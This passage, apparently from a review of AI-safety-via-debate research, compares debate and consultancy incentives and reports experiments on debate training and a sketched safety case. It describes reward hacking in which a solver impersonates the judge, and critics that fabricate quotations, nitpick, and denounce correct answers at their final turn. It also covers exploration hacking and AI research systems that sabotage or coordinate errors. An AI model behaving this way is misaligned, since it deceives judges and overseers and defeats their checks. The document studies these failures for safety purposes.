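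When equally skilled debaters speak simultaneously, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the agent score difference contains the same information as the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that this is not true of consultancy, and conclude that earlier experiments were wrong to compare debate and consultancy by accuracy.

This criticism barely weakens the 2023 result. When a consultant defends each answer half of the time and earns one point for winning and none for losing, the average reward for telling the truth exceeds the average reward for lying by twice the judge's accuracy, minus one. The gap is 48 percentage points for the human consultancies and 68 for the debates (own calculation), so debate has both the higher accuracy and the stronger incentive to tell the truth. Accuracy becomes misleading when the model chooses its answer, because a judge can then score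 well just by trusting a model that is usually right.

Averaging the agent score difference over all questions can also hide a problem. In the example with 100 questions, the difference is about −0.41 on the tempting questions and 2.94 on the others, for an average of 2.27. That average looks excellent even though the model has a reason to lie on a fifth of the questions. Researchers therefore need to calculate the difference separately for each kind of question, and they may not know in advance which kinds matter.

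Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator for some of the stronger models. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than rewarding the model for agreeing with what the judge already believed. The experiment was small. Because the researchers told the models when to lie, it measured the rewards for honesty and lying but not whether a model would learn to prefer one.

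### When models choose their side

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues came closer to a free choice of which answer to defend by looking only at sessions in which the model had argued for the answer it preferred. Its preference was correct on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of questions where the judge saw the same text as the debaters, and 71% of questions that included pictures.

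When the model acted as a consultant, judges were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. This is close to OpenTrust. If a judge accepts 90% of the consultant's answers whether or not they are true, and 88% of them are true, the judge will be right about 80% of the time (own calculation), but the model gains nothing by being right.

When there was an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices and slightly more of the right ones. On questions about a hidden text, this lowered their overall accuracy but gave the model more reason to answer correctly. A developer who compared the procedures only by accuracy would choose the one without an opponent, which gives the model a weaker incentive to answer correctly.

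Nobody trained the model in these sessions on the verdicts, so there was no reason for its preferences to change. Its developers had already trained it to be honest, among other things. The opponent had to defend whichever answer was left, so it usually had to argue for something false. Under the original proposal, both debaters could have chosen the true answer.

### Training a model on the verdicts

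The debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* learned to argue better for the answers they were assigned. Kenton and colleagues trained a model that chose its own answers for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces human ratings with the verdicts of an AI judge. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

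One copy of the model, the solver, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. Another copy, the critic, writes a short critique. A weaker model, the judge, then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. Training updates the model that plays solver and critic, but not the judge. The solver and critic are Gemini 2.5 Flash-class models, and the judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

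The researchers had an answer key, but in the debates they used it only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained solvers without a critic and one solver with the answer key in place of the judge.

| Source of reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge and training on the answer key. It also kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after the peak while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Staying near the peak matters more than closing the gap, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training and so need a method that doesn't lose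 accuracy if they continue.

This is the most direct evidence so far that debate can reward a model for choosing true answers, but it comes from only four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

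Training also failed to make the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. Both versions received more reward when the solver lost, so both learned to nitpick and rarely conceded. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic made up quotations. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

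A concurrent experiment that they discuss shows more of this behaviour. The researchers trained pairs of models, a solver and a critic, on competition mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack good solutions in harsh, emotive language, and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in its last message, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from a single run of each version. Kenton and colleagues point out that the debaters could solve most of the problems before training.

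It may seem odd that the solver improved while the judge got worse. But suppose the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy is:

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

This judge is less accurate than a coin toss, yet a correct solution is still three times as likely to win as a wrong one. A judge's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether the incentive is good. But low accuracy would still hurt people who want to use the critic's objections or the verdicts themselves.

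Findings conflict on whether the critic has to learn at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge liked best. On programming problems, selection without a critic raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and also selecting the most effective critiques added no detectable benefit. Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that an unchanging critic helped no more than having no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that selection can only find tricks the solver already uses occasionally, while training can develop new ones that an unchanging critic doesn't know how to answer. The selection experiment also used only 28 questions in its main analysis, so it could have missed a small benefit from selecting critiques.

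### What honesty needs besides accurate judges

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. They sketch a safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The system they imagine does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so the argument doesn't depend on what the system believes or wants.

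The table lists their four main claims and what a study with human debaters can contribute to each.

| Claim | Main threat | Possible evidence from human debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | The system avoids strategies that training would reinforce | None |
| A system that plays well answers correctly almost every time | Judges make systematic errors, or nobody can find the flaw in a long argument | Judges' error patterns and examples of such arguments |
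| The system's error rate stays low after deployment | The system behaves differently on new tasks | None |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | The system coordinates its errors | None |

*Exploration hacking* threatens the first claim. A system might know a strong honest counterargument but never use it, so training could never reward it. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the system has not left high-reward strategies untried, but say nobody knows how to get it reliably. Experimenters could ask students to hold back good arguments, but that would not show whether a training algorithm could overcome the same behaviour in a model.

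In a related test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training, it sometimes revealed this by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because correct answers won more often. The researchers call this a fairly mild test, since a model told to give wrong answers may be easier to retrain than one that has learned to deceive.

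Human debates are most useful for the second claim, because they can reveal which true answers people tend to reject. But training needs far more verdicts than people can provide, so Buhl and colleagues assume that a model will imitate human judges. A developer would have to show that the imitation is accurate and that the judge model is not deliberately misrepresenting people's views. Although human debates can supply verdicts to imitate, they can't show how a more capable judge model would behave.

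The sketch also relies on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested that protocol by training language models on long texts with checkable answers. They found a problem they describe as incentive misalignment, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep debating and retraining the system while people use it. The fourth depends on how much damage a few errors can do. They imagine a system that works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, returns something like a research paper, and is then reset. Suppose it takes 200 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires at least ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, only about one run in 25,000 will contain that many (own calculation).

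But an average error rate of 1% could mean that the system behaves perfectly in 99 runs and sabotages the hundredth. Buhl and colleagues try to prevent this by retraining often, checking each paper in several further debates, and resetting the data centre so that runs cannot build on one another. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating, and do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

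*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally for trying to justify systems after developers have built them. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For debate, that would mean looking, before training begins, for questions on which debaters would gain by lying, and checking again as the debaters improve. Studies with human judges could help with the initial search, but the later checks would need the trained models, because they may use strategies that no student has tried.
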